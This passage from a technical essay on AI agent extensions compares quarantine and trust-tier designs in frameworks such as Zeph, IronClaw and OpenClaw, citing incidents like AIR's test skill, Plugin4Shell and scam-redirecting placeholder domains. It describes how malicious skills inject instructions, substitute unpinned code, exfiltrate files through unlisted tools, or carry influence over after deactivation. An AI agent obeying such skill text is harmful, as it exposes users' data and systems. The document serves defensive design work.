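In another case, the security company AIR built a skill for designing web pages that directed agents to an outside page for setup instructions. AIR controlled the page and changed it after the skill had passed review, so the skill itself did not have to change. Every scanner the company tried had rated the skill safe, and by AIR's own count the skill reached about 26,000 agents, as The Hacker News reported in June 2026. AIR designed the test to be harmless and collected only users' email addresses.

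In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) retraced the test from public GitHub records and found no malicious line in the skill's file. The instructions were what a careful author might write for new software, except that the link led to a lookalike site instead of the real product's documentation. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to know the correct address or check who owned the one in the file.

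Zeph, Moltis and Hermes could all have correctly reported that the skill was unchanged. One remedy is to include a copy of the linked instructions in the package, so that a hash covers them. The copy would go out of date, but updating it would count as a change and lead to another review. For pages that must stay live, the framework can only limit what the agent does after reading them.

Linked pages can also become dangerous without any action by the skill's author. Some authors use made-up web addresses as placeholders in their examples, but other people can own those addresses. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found such addresses redirecting visitors to scams and counted 349 agent skills that cited them. The redirects were cloaked (shown only to some visitors), so a reviewer who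 opened the link might have noticed nothing wrong.

### Plugin4Shell

Recording an approved version helps only if the framework checks that it received that version. AIR found in May 2026 that the major programming agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not make this check. Plugin marketplaces can pin a plugin to a reviewed commit. The agents requested the pinned commit but never confirmed which code had arrived, so an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code while the pin still looked correct. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell and built working demonstrations against all four agents (Help Net Security, *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026).

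Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could reach users through a plugin they had reviewed and installed months earlier. The attacker could be the plugin's original author or someone who had taken over the repository. AIR says such takeovers are common and counted 925 hijacked skills in use by 134,000 agents, though these are the company's own figures.

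Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. When AIR published its findings in September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own hosting service prevents the substitution, but the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the agent fetches the code on the user's machine, so the agent has to compare the commit it received with the pinned one and stop if they differ.

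Red Hat Developer (2026) warned that some Claude Code plugins have updates that aren't pinned to a version or content hash. A user who reinstalls such a plugin gets whatever is in the main branch of its repository at that moment, including any malicious change the maintainers have not yet noticed.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic updates wherever an agent does not fully verify them. This is sensible for plugins with powerful access, but it delays security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to download updates automatically and quarantine them until someone has reviewed them.

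Even a correctly installed update may not take effect immediately. Zhang and colleagues tested two real OpenClaw security updates to how skills are packaged, one of which kept private version-control data out of the finished packages. In 12 runs after an update, the agent kept using a saved reference to the old code, and all 12 executed the old version even though the records listed the new one as active and selected. The 24 runs that looked up or verified the version again before the call used the new one. A framework should therefore check the code it is about to run, not only its record of what is installed.

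### Who may promote an extension

In Zeph, the user can promote a skill with a single command. Like Moltis, Zeph does not require evidence that anyone has read the files. This may be adequate for one person's computer, but in a company, one employee's hasty promotion could expose shared systems, so it makes sense to reserve promotion for designated reviewers.

An agent that can't raise a skill's tier could still get around the restrictions by rewriting a skill that already has a high tier. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a skill stay fixed for the session once the framework has loaded it. If the agent tries to edit the skill, a person has to approve the change, and the framework logs the decision along with hashes of the skill from before and after the edit. An approved edit counts as a new skill and must be verified before the next session. By default, Hermes instead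 lets its agent rewrite skills without asking, but users can turn on a setting that holds each change until they have seen and approved it.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a stricter standard of evidence, in which software checks whether a skill can exceed the powers it declares and an authorized person signs the results. The framework repeats the checks at startup before granting the highest level. At that level, it no longer asks the user to approve irreversible actions that the skill has declared. In a worked example, a human reviewer missed a skill's undeclared power to write files, but the first check found it. According to the paper, undeclared powers are common because skill authors change their scripts and forget to update the declarations.

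The proof in the example covers only sessions of up to 100 steps, and it shows that the skill stays within its declared powers, not that it uses them well. A skill that declares access to files and the network could still send the wrong file to the wrong place. For most extensions, a realistic standard for promotion is for a person to review every file in one exact version, with a scan to help find hidden text. Time spent in quarantine without incident is much weaker evidence, since the skills.sh clones also behaved well at first.

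### Revoking a tier

A Zeph user can block a skill at any time, and a skill that is later unblocked returns to quarantine, not to its former tier. Moltis has an emergency control that disables all third-party skills and plugins at once. Other programs can trigger it too, so a company could presumably use it on many machines. Moltis also logs installations, trust changes and detected version changes, which helps investigators work out when a bad version arrived.

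Removing an extension from a marketplace does not remove it from users' computers. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took down the malicious Paperclip clones within 12 hours of Zenity's report. But TechRadar noted that people who had already installed them had to delete them by hand, and Zenity warned that copies might remain in other repositories and directories. The file for AIR's test skill was still on GitHub in September, three months after the company revealed what it was. Marketplaces could publish lists of withdrawn versions, and frameworks could check those lists before loading an extension. Listing versions by hash would identify the same file under any name, although an attacker could get around the list by changing one character in the file.

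Revocation also has to apply to sessions already running. The text of a demoted skill may still be in the model's context window, and a program may still have the old code in memory. The safest response is to apply the lower tier to the next tool call, then end the session and restart the framework. In 378 test runs by Zhang and colleagues, restoring a trusted version reduced harmful outcomes from 216 to zero.

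None of this undoes what an extension did while it had access. Zenity advises treating a computer as compromised if the password-stealing program ran on it, and replacing every credential it could have reached if there is any doubt. Deleting the extension may not stop the attack. Trent describes malware that adds itself to the settings of programming tools, where it can survive the removal of the package that installed it.

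## Which tools a quarantined extension loses: deny lists and allow lists

Quarantine protects a user only if the framework withholds the right tools. A framework can list the forbidden tools and permit everything else (a deny list), or list the permitted tools and forbid everything else (an allow list). Let U be the set of all the tools an agent has, D the deny list and R the allow list. The usable tools are then:

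- with a deny list, U \ D, meaning every tool except those in D
- with an allow list, U ∩ R, meaning only the tools that are also in R

If someone has sorted every tool correctly, the two rules can permit the same tools, but they differ when U changes. A new tool is on neither list until a developer adds it, so the agent can use it under a deny list but not under an allow list. Renaming a tool has the same effect. A forgotten entry in a deny list therefore leaves a security hole that can go unnoticed for a long time, whereas users will probably complain about the feature they lose when an allow list is missing an entry.

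Zeph uses a deny list for quarantined skills. IronClaw, a personal AI assistant that its developers promote as secure, uses an allow list.

### Zeph's deny list

Version 0.18.5 of Zeph withholds ten tools while a quarantined skill is active. They appear in Zeph's *trust_gate.rs* (2026), the source file that enforces the tiers, in four classes:

| Class | Tools |
|---|---|
| Shell | `bash` |
| File changes | `write`, `edit`, `delete_path`, `move_path`, `copy_path`, `create_directory` |
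| Web access | `web_scrape`, `fetch` |
| Lasting memory | `memory_save` |

The shell is the most important entry because it can replace most of the others. One command can overwrite a file or send data to a web server, so an agent that lost `write` and `fetch` but kept `bash` could still do both. The *Tools invoke API* page of the OpenClaw framework's documentation warns that blocking the file-writing tools does not make an agent read-only if it can still run commands.

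Tools that change files can destroy a user's work or be used to run code later. For example, an agent that can write files could alter a script that the user runs every morning. Moving and copying belong in this class because either might replace an existing file. Creating an empty folder is the least harmful operation on the list, and Zeph may include it only for completeness.

Web access can leak data, since a skill could have the agent fetch a page whose address contains a password the agent has just read. The fetched page can also contain new instructions that no reviewer has seen, as AIR's test skill demonstrated.

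The last class covers notes that the agent saves for future sessions. A quarantined skill could have the agent save a line such as "always download updates from this address". The note might remain after the user removed the skill, and the agent could read it in a later session with all its tools restored.

A quarantined skill can still read files with the `read` tool, as Zeph's automated tests confirm. Users can block access to particular files, such as those that usually hold passwords, but Zeph 0.22.4 blocks none from being read by default. The deny list therefore does more to stop an agent from acting on a secret than from seeing it.

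By version 0.21.4, Zeph (2026) had added two more entries, `load_skill` and `invoke_skill`, bringing the total to twelve. Both tools bring the text of another skill into the conversation. A code comment gives the reason as "side-channel injection", meaning a quarantined skill could use these tools to add instructions while the agent is working. Zeph also exempts `invoke_skill` from several other safety checks, which makes it a more attractive target.

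### IronClaw's allow list

IronClaw has two trust levels for skills. "Trusted" skills are those the user put in place, and the agent keeps all its tools while using them. For "installed" skills, IronClaw 0.22.0 leaves the agent only eight tools:

- `memory_search`, `memory_read` and `memory_tree`, for looking through the agent's stored memory
- `time`, `echo` and `json`, for telling the time, repeating a message and handling structured data
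- `skill_list` and `skill_search`, for finding skills

To add a tool to the allow list, a developer has to show that it has no side effects, meaning that it doesn't write files, make network requests, run commands or change any stored state. IronClaw's security team also has to review the addition. If a developer creates a new tool and forgets to add it to the list, the tool stays unavailable to installed skills.

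IronClaw has many other built-in tools, including ones for reading files, making web requests, sending messages, running background jobs and scheduling tasks. The allow list excludes all of them without naming any. File reading seems to meet the standard, since reading a file changes nothing, but excluding it keeps the user's documents away from the model while a stranger's text is influencing the model. The model can still use the memory tools to access whatever the agent has stored about the user, but it has no web or messaging tool to send that information to someone else.

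An allow list is only as safe as the tools on it. Paperclip's *trust and low trust review* describes a built-in list for agents that examine untrusted code changes. It permits `git.read`, `github.pr.read` and `tests.local`, which let the agent read the code, read the proposed change and run local tests. The documentation labels these tools read-only, but testing a stranger's change usually means running the stranger's code. Paperclip deals with this risk by requiring a sandbox for such work and limiting which passwords and keys the agent can use.

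### Four tools under both lists

Suppose the stock-price skill is in quarantine, and its instructions lead the model to try four tools. The model tries to read a file with the user's holdings, run the setup script and call `github_run_command`, a tool from an MCP server the user has connected. It also tries to call `send_email`, a hypothetical tool that the framework's developers have just built in without updating either list.

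| Tool | Zeph 0.18.5 | IronClaw 0.22.0 |
|---|---|---|
| File read | Allowed | Withheld |
| Shell command | Refused | Withheld |
| MCP tool `github_run_command` | Refused by a separate rule | Withheld |
| New built-in tool `send_email` | Allowed | Withheld |

In Zeph the skill can read a file to find out which shares the user owns. IronClaw's stricter list doesn't allow that, so the user would have to type or paste their holdings into the chat.

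Both systems block the shell command, so the setup script does not run. Both also block the MCP tool, `github_run_command`. The tool matches nothing on Zeph's deny list, and Zeph blocks it only under a separate rule against all registered MCP tools during quarantine. IronClaw needs no extra rule because it permits only eight tools, and `github_run_command` is not one of them.

The deny list fails on the new email tool. `send_email` is not on the list and does not come from an MCP server, so Zeph's tier check lets it through. The user's own permission policy might stop it, but in Zeph's "supervised" mode this part of the program skips the policy for any tool without an explicit rule, and a new tool would not have one. The skill could then have the agent read the file of holdings and email it to a stranger. Allowing `read` seemed reasonable when the agent had no way to send anything out, but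 no one reconsidered that decision when the email tool was added.

Something similar has already happened in Zeph. The component list for version 0.22.0 contains no search tool, but version 0.22.4 has one named `web_search`, which sends a query to the search company Brave and returns titles, addresses and short extracts. That name matches none of the twelve entries in version 0.21.4's deny list, so quarantine would withhold the tool only if the developers also extended the list. The risk is smaller than with email because `web_search` is off by default and an attacker would have trouble retrieving data from a query sent to Brave. Still, a query can disclose private information to an outside company, and an extract can carry text from an attacker's page.

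### Matching tools by name

Deny lists and allow lists both depend on matching tool names correctly, and Zeph's early deny list got one wrong. Version 0.15.0 withheld only three tools from quarantined skills: `bash`, `file_write` and `web_scrape`. But Zeph's file-writing tools had names like `write` and `edit`, so the `file_write` entry matched nothing. A comment in the later code calls it a "dead rule". The tier check therefore did not stop a quarantined skill from changing files.

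This kind of mistake causes no visible failure, because a deny rule that matches nothing blocks no calls and file writes continue to work. The same mistake in an allow list would have made a useful tool unavailable, and someone would probably have noticed.

Zeph had corrected the list by version 0.15.2, but its user documentation still lists the original three tools. According to the documentation, Zeph also puts a notice before a quarantined skill's text to tell the model which tools it cannot use, and this notice lists the same three. A model that relies on the notice might plan a task around `edit` or an MCP tool, and Zeph would then refuse the call.

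MCP tools make matching harder because their names include the name of the server. A server for working with files might offer `filesystem_write`, which does the same job as Zeph's own `write`. Zeph therefore refuses a tool if its name is identical to an entry on the list or ends with an underscore followed by an entry. The tests in version 0.18.5 show how this works out:

| Tool name | Does the name match? | Reason |
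|---|---|---|
| `filesystem_write` | Yes | It ends in `_write` |
| `http_fetch` | Yes | It ends in `_fetch` |
| `filesystem_write_file` | No | It ends in `_file` |
| `server_prefetch` | No | It ends in `_prefetch` |
| `server_save` | No | The entry is `memory_save`, so `save` alone is not enough |
| `shell_execute` | No | The list has no entry `execute` |

The rule can also catch harmless tools whose names happen to have a matching ending, which Zeph's developers consider acceptable in quarantine. Missing a tool that should be blocked is more serious, and the rule misses `filesystem_write_file`, the example of an MCP tool name in the code's own comments.

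Zeph now has a blanket rule that makes up for this. After the MCP servers connect at startup, the framework records the names of all their tools. While a quarantined skill is active, Zeph refuses every tool in that record, whatever its name, even one that only reports the weather. If an MCP tool were missing from the record, only the name-ending rule could block it. Both rules are unchanged in Zeph 0.20.1.

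The blanket rule is crude, but it makes sense for external tools. An MCP server's author chooses its tools' names, and a hostile author could give the name `tidy_up` to a tool that deletes files. A list of forbidden names works better for built-in tools, because the same developers control both the tools and the list.

Zeph has an older format in which the model calls a tool by writing a command in a marked block of text. These calls have no tool name to check, so Zeph blocks them all during quarantine, on the principle that it should not run a tool it can't identify.

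An allow list can have problems with names too. IronClaw's filter checks only whether a tool's name is on the list. If an MCP server could register its own tool under the name `time`, the filter would permit that tool. IronClaw therefore depends on other parts of the program to keep names unique.

Zeph's newer code takes a better approach in a separate feature called scopes, which lets the person running the agent define the permitted tools for each type of task. Scopes use full names that include the tool's origin, so `builtin:read` cannot be confused with a `read` tool from an MCP server. If a pattern for built-in tools matches nothing, Zeph reports a fatal error, which would have exposed `file_write` immediately. For MCP tools, Zeph only issues a warning, since a server may connect later. Names are still easy to get wrong. One example scope in the documentation for version 0.22.4 includes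 `builtin:shell`, but the same page gives the shell tool's name as `bash`. Unless another built-in tool is named `shell`, that pattern matches nothing.

Even a correct name reveals little about what a particular call will do. OpenClaw can use a command named `system.run` to run commands on other computers the user has paired with it. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the deny list for these computers matches exact command names and ignores the shell text inside a command. A user can therefore use the list to block `system.run` entirely, but not to block only the destructive commands run through it.

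### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

A framework can withhold a tool either by leaving it off the list it gives the model at the start or by refusing to carry out the model's calls to it.

IronClaw removes every tool that is not on the allow list before the tool descriptions reach the model. It also produces a short explanation of why it removed tools, including their number and names. If a session uses several skills, IronClaw applies the lowest trust level among them.

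Zeph restricts a quarantined skill by refusing tool calls. While the skill is active, the part of Zeph that enforces the tiers still passes on the complete list of tools, including `bash`. If the model tries to call `bash`, Zeph returns an error saying it denied the tool because of the quarantine, even if the user has approved the call.

Hiding denied tools lets the model plan a task around the tools it has, without wasting steps on calls that will fail. A persuasive skill will also have a harder time getting the model to use a shell if the model has no description of the shell or its inputs.

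But a model could still write a call for a tool that IronClaw has removed from its list. Hiding tools relies on the assumption, stated in IronClaw's comments, that the model can't call tools "it doesn't know exist". A skill's instructions could supply that knowledge by giving the name `shell` and the exact format of a call. The conversation might also include shell calls from before the installed skill became active.

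IronClaw's filter edits the list of tools sent to the model, but nothing in its source file checks whether the model calls a hidden tool anyway. The dispatcher, which carries out tool calls, would have to refuse such a call. The comments describe the filter as a "hard security gate", but the filter alone does not guarantee that a call to a hidden tool will fail.

Refusal doesn't depend on what the model knows. It also leaves a record that can help identify suspicious skills, such as a stock-price skill whose instructions repeatedly lead to attempts at shell access. But a legitimate skill can produce the same record. Zeph's monitor of recent tool calls counts refusals as errors, so a quarantined skill that needs a shell for a legitimate reason could set off a warning. In version 0.22.4, the monitor only reports such patterns, and other parts of the program handle any blocking.

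The safest arrangement is to remove restricted tools from the model's list and also refuse any calls to them. Zeph's *scope.rs* (2026) already does this for tools outside a scope, but the person running the agent sets the scope by type of task, not by the tier of the active skill. A framework could apply the same method to quarantine, with the dispatcher enforcing the same list of tools that the model is given.

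### Scheduling, other agents and the agent's settings

Shells and file changes are obvious dangers. OpenClaw's deny list, which serves a different purpose from Zeph's, includes several less obvious ones.

OpenClaw's gateway, the central program that connects its agents to tools and chat services, lets other software call a single tool directly over HTTP. In most configurations, the caller needs the gateway's credentials. By default, the gateway refuses these calls for certain tools, even if the normal rules would allow them. The documentation packaged with OpenClaw 2026.5.7 lists 13 such tools and gives a reason for each.

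Seven of them run commands or change files. Five others give an agent power beyond the current conversation:

- `cron` creates scheduled jobs, which keep running after the chat that created them has ended.
- `sessions_spawn` starts another agent. OpenClaw treats the ability to do this remotely as equivalent to running code remotely.
- `sessions_send` puts a message into another session, where an agent with more access might act on it.
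- `gateway` controls OpenClaw itself, and the reason given for blocking it is to prevent changes to the settings over HTTP.
- `nodes` passes commands to the user's paired computers, where it can reach `system.run`.

The remaining entry, `whatsapp_login`, is there because a call over HTTP would hang, rather than for safety. The tool requires the user to scan a code in a terminal window. A later copy of OpenClaw's documentation no longer lists it.

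Tools that schedule tasks or start agents matter for quarantine because they can move work out of the session where the restrictions apply. A quarantined skill that could use `cron` might schedule a task for the next morning, when the skill would no longer be active. With `sessions_spawn`, it could hand the task to a new agent that might have different permissions. Zeph's ten deny-list entries include neither kind of tool, so a built-in tool of either kind would be available in quarantine unless its name matched an entry. IronClaw has built-in tools for scheduled tasks and background jobs, and its allow list excludes them automatically.

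Reading an agent's settings can expose passwords and the layout of the user's network, which is partly why OpenClaw reserves its `gateway` tool for the owner. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the tool can read settings and start software updates, but it can no longer change settings.

OpenClaw's list shows how a deny list tends to grow. On February 13, 2026, the list in OpenClaw (2026) had only four entries: `sessions_spawn`, `sessions_send`, `gateway` and `whatsapp_login`. It did not yet include the shell or file tools. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes a weaker starting point, when the HTTP route did not block the two session tools by default. Anyone with the gateway's credentials could have used them to create or control agent sessions. By version 2026.5.7, the list had more than tripled.

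OpenClaw's list applies to tool calls made over HTTP, whichever skills are active, and is not based on trust tiers. It does not apply when an agent uses its tools in an ordinary chat, so an agent following a skill from an anonymous author could still run shell commands there if OpenClaw's other rules allowed it. The owner can also remove entries from the list.

OpenClaw users can approximate quarantine by creating a separate agent for trying out unfamiliar skills, since each agent can have its own set of tools. The documentation recommends denying `gateway`, `cron`, `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` to any agent that handles untrusted content. One of its examples is a "family" agent that runs in a sandbox, can use only the `read` tool and cannot change the files in its workspace. A separate agent takes more effort than an automatic tier, and it protects users only if they remember to keep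 unfamiliar skills away from their main agent.

By default, an OpenClaw agent with access to the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations, even on other services, for example from a web chat to a Discord channel. The tool is a real counterpart to the hypothetical `send_email`, but neither the HTTP deny list nor the four recommended denials include it. Users can confine an agent's messages to the current conversation by changing two settings.

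### What an extension requests and what it receives

A tier sets an upper limit on what an extension can use, but many extensions need much less. A skill that formats documents has no use for a web tool even after the user has promoted it. The user may also have rules of their own, whatever tier the skill is in. A framework can combine these by treating an extension's list of tools as a request and granting only what the tier and the user's policy also permit. If Q is the set of tools the extension requests, T the set its tier permits and P the set the user's policy permits, then:

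usable tools = Q ∩ T ∩ P

In *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, the security company grith, which sells software that restricts what AI agents can do, recommends letting a skill request authority but not grant it to itself. The framework or an outside policy would compare the request with what the user allows.

Suppose the stock-price skill requests `read`, `bash` and `fetch`. The user's policy permits `read` and `bash` but forbids `fetch`. While the skill is in quarantine under Zeph's deny list, the tier permits only `read` of the three, so the skill gets `read`. If the user later promotes it to trusted, the tier permits all three, and the skill gets `read` and `bash`. It still doesn't get `fetch`, which the user's policy forbids, or `write`, which it never requested.

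Under this rule, requesting extra tools doesn't help a malicious author, because the extension still gets only those its tier and policy permit. An honest author can limit the harm from a mistake by requesting fewer tools. The optional tool list in SKILL.md, by contrast, generally only pre-approves tools.

The main difficulty is that most skills have no list of requested tools, and many existing lists are incomplete, as Pandey and colleagues found. If a framework treated a missing list as a request for no tools, most existing skills would stop working. It is more practical to let a skill without a list use whatever its tier and the user's policy permit, and to enforce the list when an author provides one. Careless authors would then have a reason to omit the list, so a marketplace or company might eventually require it.

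Parts of the rule already exist. In Zeph 0.22.4, a tool call must pass the scope check for the current task, then the policy check, then the tier check. Any of these can refuse the call, and none can restore a tool that another has refused. In Zeph 0.18.5, a user's rule against the administrator command `sudo` applies even to a trusted skill. The add-on nr-llm considers the tools that skills request. According to TYPO3's documentation, it ignores requests from skills below the minimum trust level if an administrator has raised that minimum above the default.

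Tool lists are also imprecise. As grith points out, a skill that lists `Read` does not specify which files it needs, and permission to run git does not specify which code repository or whose password. The company suggests that skills instead request particular folders, programs, network addresses and credentials. The stock-price skill could then request permission to read one file of holdings and connect to one price service, and the framework could refuse everything else. The standard skill format cannot express such a request, and grith's own product does not yet read SKILL.md or identify which skill caused an action.

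## Several extensions in one session: whose tier applies

Two or three skills from different tiers may be active while an agent works on a single request. When the model writes a shell call, the framework has to decide which skill's tier applies.

### Why a tool call can't be traced to one skill

A framework can't reliably identify which skill prompted a tool call, so it can't simply apply that skill's tier. The instructions of all active skills enter the same context window, along with the user's request and earlier tool results, and the model writes each call based on all of this text. The call doesn't record which passage led to it, and often no single passage did. For instance, a deployment skill might supply a command while a formatting skill supplies one of the file names in it.

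Labels on the skills help only a little. IronClaw puts each active skill between tags that give its name, version and trust level. It also neutralizes imitation tags inside a skill, so that untrusted text can't be mistaken for a second, trusted skill. After each installed skill, it adds a note instructing the model to treat the text as suggestions only. These labels may help the model keep the skills apart, but the calls it writes don't include them. Asking the model which skill it was following would also be unreliable, because a malicious skill could include instructions on how to answer.

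*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem it calls attribution confusion, in which an agent cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from malicious ones in the material it reads. Skills make this harder because they are meant to give the agent instructions, so instructions in a skill don't stand out as suspicious the way they would in an email.

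### The lowest-tier rule

The common answer is to treat every tool call as if the least trusted active skill had prompted it. If A is the set of active skills, then:

effective tier = min { tier(s) : s ∈ A }

Activating another skill can lower the effective tier but never raise it. According to the IronClaw 0.24.0 documentation, this rule is meant to prevent "privilege escalation through skill mixing", in which an untrusted skill gains powers by being active alongside a trusted one.

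When two trust levels are combined, the less trusted one should apply, but a developer could easily implement this rule backwards. IronClaw gives installed skills the value 0 and trusted skills the value 1, and takes the minimum. A comment warns developers not to reorder the two, since the minimum would then be the more trusted level. Zeph numbers its tiers in the opposite direction, from 0 for trusted to 3 for blocked, so its function for combining two levels, described in Zeph's *SkillTrustLevel*, has to return the one with the higher number.

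If Zeph applied the rule literally to its four tiers, one blocked skill would disable every tool. But Zeph refuses to load the text of blocked skills, which should keep them from becoming active.

Taking a minimum also assumes that each tier permits everything the tier below it permits. If a company had one tier with web access but no shell, and another with a shell but no web access, neither would be lower than the other. When skills from both were active, the framework would have to permit only the tools that both tiers allow, so the agent would lose both the shell and the web.

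### How a deployment skill loses its shell

Suppose an IronClaw user has written a skill that runs shell commands to deploy a new version of a website. The user put it in the workspace, so it is trusted. The user has also installed a formatting skill from a public registry.

1. The user writes, "Deploy version 2 and format the release notes."
2. IronClaw compares the message with keywords, patterns and tags that the skills' authors have listed. "Deploy" matches the deployment skill and "format" matches the formatting skill, so both become active.
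3. The lowest trust level among them is "installed", which becomes the effective tier.
4. The framework removes every tool that is not on the allow list for installed skills. IronClaw's developers included an automated test of this mixed case, with nine tools. The filter removes three of them: `shell`, `http` and `memory_write`.
5. The model has complete instructions for deploying the website and no tool with which to follow them.

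Nothing is wrong with either skill, and the user can get the work done by sending the two requests as separate messages. But the user may not realize this, because in the chat loop of version 0.22.0, IronClaw writes its explanation of the removed tools to a debug log, which few people read.

An untrusted skill's author can also cause the problem by choosing broad keywords. IronClaw accepts at most 20 keywords, five patterns and ten tags per skill, and ignores keywords and tags shorter than three characters. These limits reduce accidental matches, but a formatting skill could still use "deploy" as a keyword, and the user would then lose the shell during every deployment. Losing the shell is safe in itself, but a frustrated user might promote the formatting skill just to get the shell back.

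The rule also depends on what counts as active. Most frameworks put the description of every installed skill into the model's instructions on every turn, according to *Skills registry threat models* (2026). A skill the user installed and forgot can therefore influence the model without ever becoming active, for example through hidden text in its description. IronClaw is less exposed because the framework itself chooses the skills, and its chat loop adds only the active ones to the prompt.

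Counting every installed skill as active would close this gap, but one untrusted skill would put every session into quarantine. It seems better to make the sk  descriptions harmless. *Skills registry threat models* suggests checking whether a framework limits their length, cleans their content and presents them to the model as data, and whether users can list the skills that contribute to the prompt.

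### When the restriction should end

IronClaw selects the active skills for each user message from the text of that message alone. It keeps that selection until it has answered, and filters the tools again before every step, so the restriction also covers tools that appear partway through. For the next message, it gives the model the earlier conversation but does not carry over the earlier tier.

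The table shows three messages in one conversation, and compares IronClaw's rule with one that keeps the lowest tier until the conversation ends.

| Message | Active skill | Tier under IronClaw's rule | Tier if the restriction lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deploy version 2." | Deployment | Trusted | Trusted |
| "Format the release notes." | Formatting | Installed | Installed |
| "Now deploy the fix." | Deployment | Trusted | Installed |

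The two rules differ on the third message. By then, the formatting skill's text is no longer in the prompt, but the reply the model wrote under its influence is still in the conversation. A malicious formatting skill could have made the model end that reply with "To finish publishing, run this command", followed by a command that downloads malware. If the user answers "Go ahead", the message may match no skill. IronClaw then restores every tool, and the command looks like the model's own earlier advice. The tier would not stop the call, though a request for the user's approval still might.

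Zeph's design has the same gap. The gate that enforces its tiers stores a single effective tier for all tool calls. That tier starts at trusted, and each new setting replaces the old one, so the gate keeps no record that the session was ever in quarantine. According to the manual for Zeph 0.20.0, the restriction applies "when a quarantined skill is active", but the manual does not cover what happens once the skill is no longer active.

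A skill can also keep influencing the model after its text is gone. When the model calls `load_skill`, it receives the skill's text as a tool result. By default, Zeph keeps six tool calls and their results in context, then has a model summarize the oldest. The summary might keep a quarantined skill's instruction but drop the warning Zeph placed around it.

Saved memories last even longer. Quarantine withholds the `memory_save` tool, but Zeph also has a setting, off by default, that automatically saves the agent's replies to long-term memory. The framework saves them without a tool call from the model, so a deny list of tools would not prevent it.

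SkillToolScope, a published software component, limits an agent to the tools a skill lists until the model activates another skill. If the new skill has no list, the limits disappear. The tool for activating skills always remains available. This is a reasonable way to keep a benign skill to its intended task, but a trust tier that worked this way would be easy to bypass, because a quarantined skill could contain instructions to activate an unrestricted one.

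### Biba's low-water mark

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before language models. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, asked how to keep unreliable information from corrupting important data and programs. Every program and every piece of data gets an integrity level. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program's level changes whenever it reads something:

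new level of program = min(old level of program, level of data)

A program may modify data and call other programs only at or below its current level. In one of Biba's examples, a program at the top level reads data one level down. Its own level then falls, so it can no longer modify top-level data.

Biba proved that under this policy, information can't reach a higher level than it started at, however many programs pass it along. Reading the information lowers a program to the information's level if the program was above it, and a program can write only to data at or below its own level.

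An agent fits this description well if we treat it as the program and everything it reads as data. Reading the formatting skill lowers the agent's tier, and the tier stays down after the skill becomes inactive, as in the last column of the table. The "minimum" in Biba's formula also covers levels that can't all be ranked in a single order. The minimum of two levels is then the highest level that is no higher than either, much like permitting only the tools that both tiers allow.

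Biba acknowledged the policy's "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lock itself out of data it needs and recover only by starting over. This matters less for an agent, because a user can open a new conversation in seconds. But the untrusted influence carries over if the user pastes in the old conversation or the agent reads notes it saved there.

Biba also described two policies that keep a program's level fixed. The "strict integrity" policy forbids a program from reading anything below its level. For an agent, this would mean refusing to activate the formatting skill in a conversation that needs a shell. The user would have to choose between the two, but would not lose the shell halfway through a deployment. The "ring" policy lets a program read anything and makes the program responsible for checking it. An agent framework without trust tiers works roughly like this, since it relies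 on the model to ignore bad instructions. Biba wanted someone to verify that the program made those checks properly, and nobody can yet do that for a language model.

In another variant, data that a program modifies also falls to the program's level. A note saved to memory during quarantine would then stay marked as quarantined and would lower the tier of any later session that read it. Biba thought this variant ill-suited to computer systems because careless use would eventually reduce every program and all data to the lowest level. An agent that read all its notes in every session would have the same problem. A framework could avoid this by keeping quarantined notes out of trusted sessions until the user has reviewed them.

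### Stack inspection and execution history

Java and Microsoft's .NET used stack inspection to handle a similar problem when they began to run code from strangers alongside trusted code. A running program's call stack lists the pieces of code that have started but not yet finished. When one of them attempts something sensitive, such as deleting a file, the system allows it only if every piece of code on the stack has permission.

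*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes an attack that this check misses. A trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file, then deletes the file with that name. The plug-in returns the location of a password file. By the time the program deletes it, the plug-in has finished and left the stack. Only trusted code remains, so stack inspection allows the deletion.

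Their alternative takes account of all the code that has run. Each piece of code has a fixed set of rights, and the program's current rights shrink whenever a piece runs:

new rights = old rights ∩ rights of the code that runs

In the example, the program loses the right to delete files as soon as the plug-in runs and does not regain it when the plug-in finishes.

IronClaw's rule resembles stack inspection because it considers only the skills that are active for the current message. A language model's context is much more like an execution history, because text stays there until something removes it and can affect every later tool call, even if its source is no longer active.

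The history-based approach suits a language model even better than it suits ordinary software. Abadi and Fournet describe their method as an approximation, since it records which code has run but not which data that code affected. In ordinary software, a programmer can sometimes show that a plug-in's result never reached a certain command. But any sentence in a language model's context might affect any later call, so the list of what the model has read is usually the best available basis for judgment.

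However, the method blocks a great deal of harmless work. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (2007) points out that the method may stop authorized code from doing something sensitive merely because less trusted code ran earlier. This would happen to the deployment skill in the third message.

In Abadi and Fournet's design, a trusted program that has run untrusted code can use an operation called "Accept" to take responsibility for the result, after checking it, and restore the rights it had before. In their sample code, the untrusted part returns a whole number, which the program rejects if it is negative. Such a check is much harder to write for two pages of formatted release notes, where any paragraph could hide an instruction to the model. An agent framework could safely restore a tier in the middle of a conversation only if it removed the untrusted text from the context and kept only a result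 that it could check.

### A separate agent for each untrusted skill

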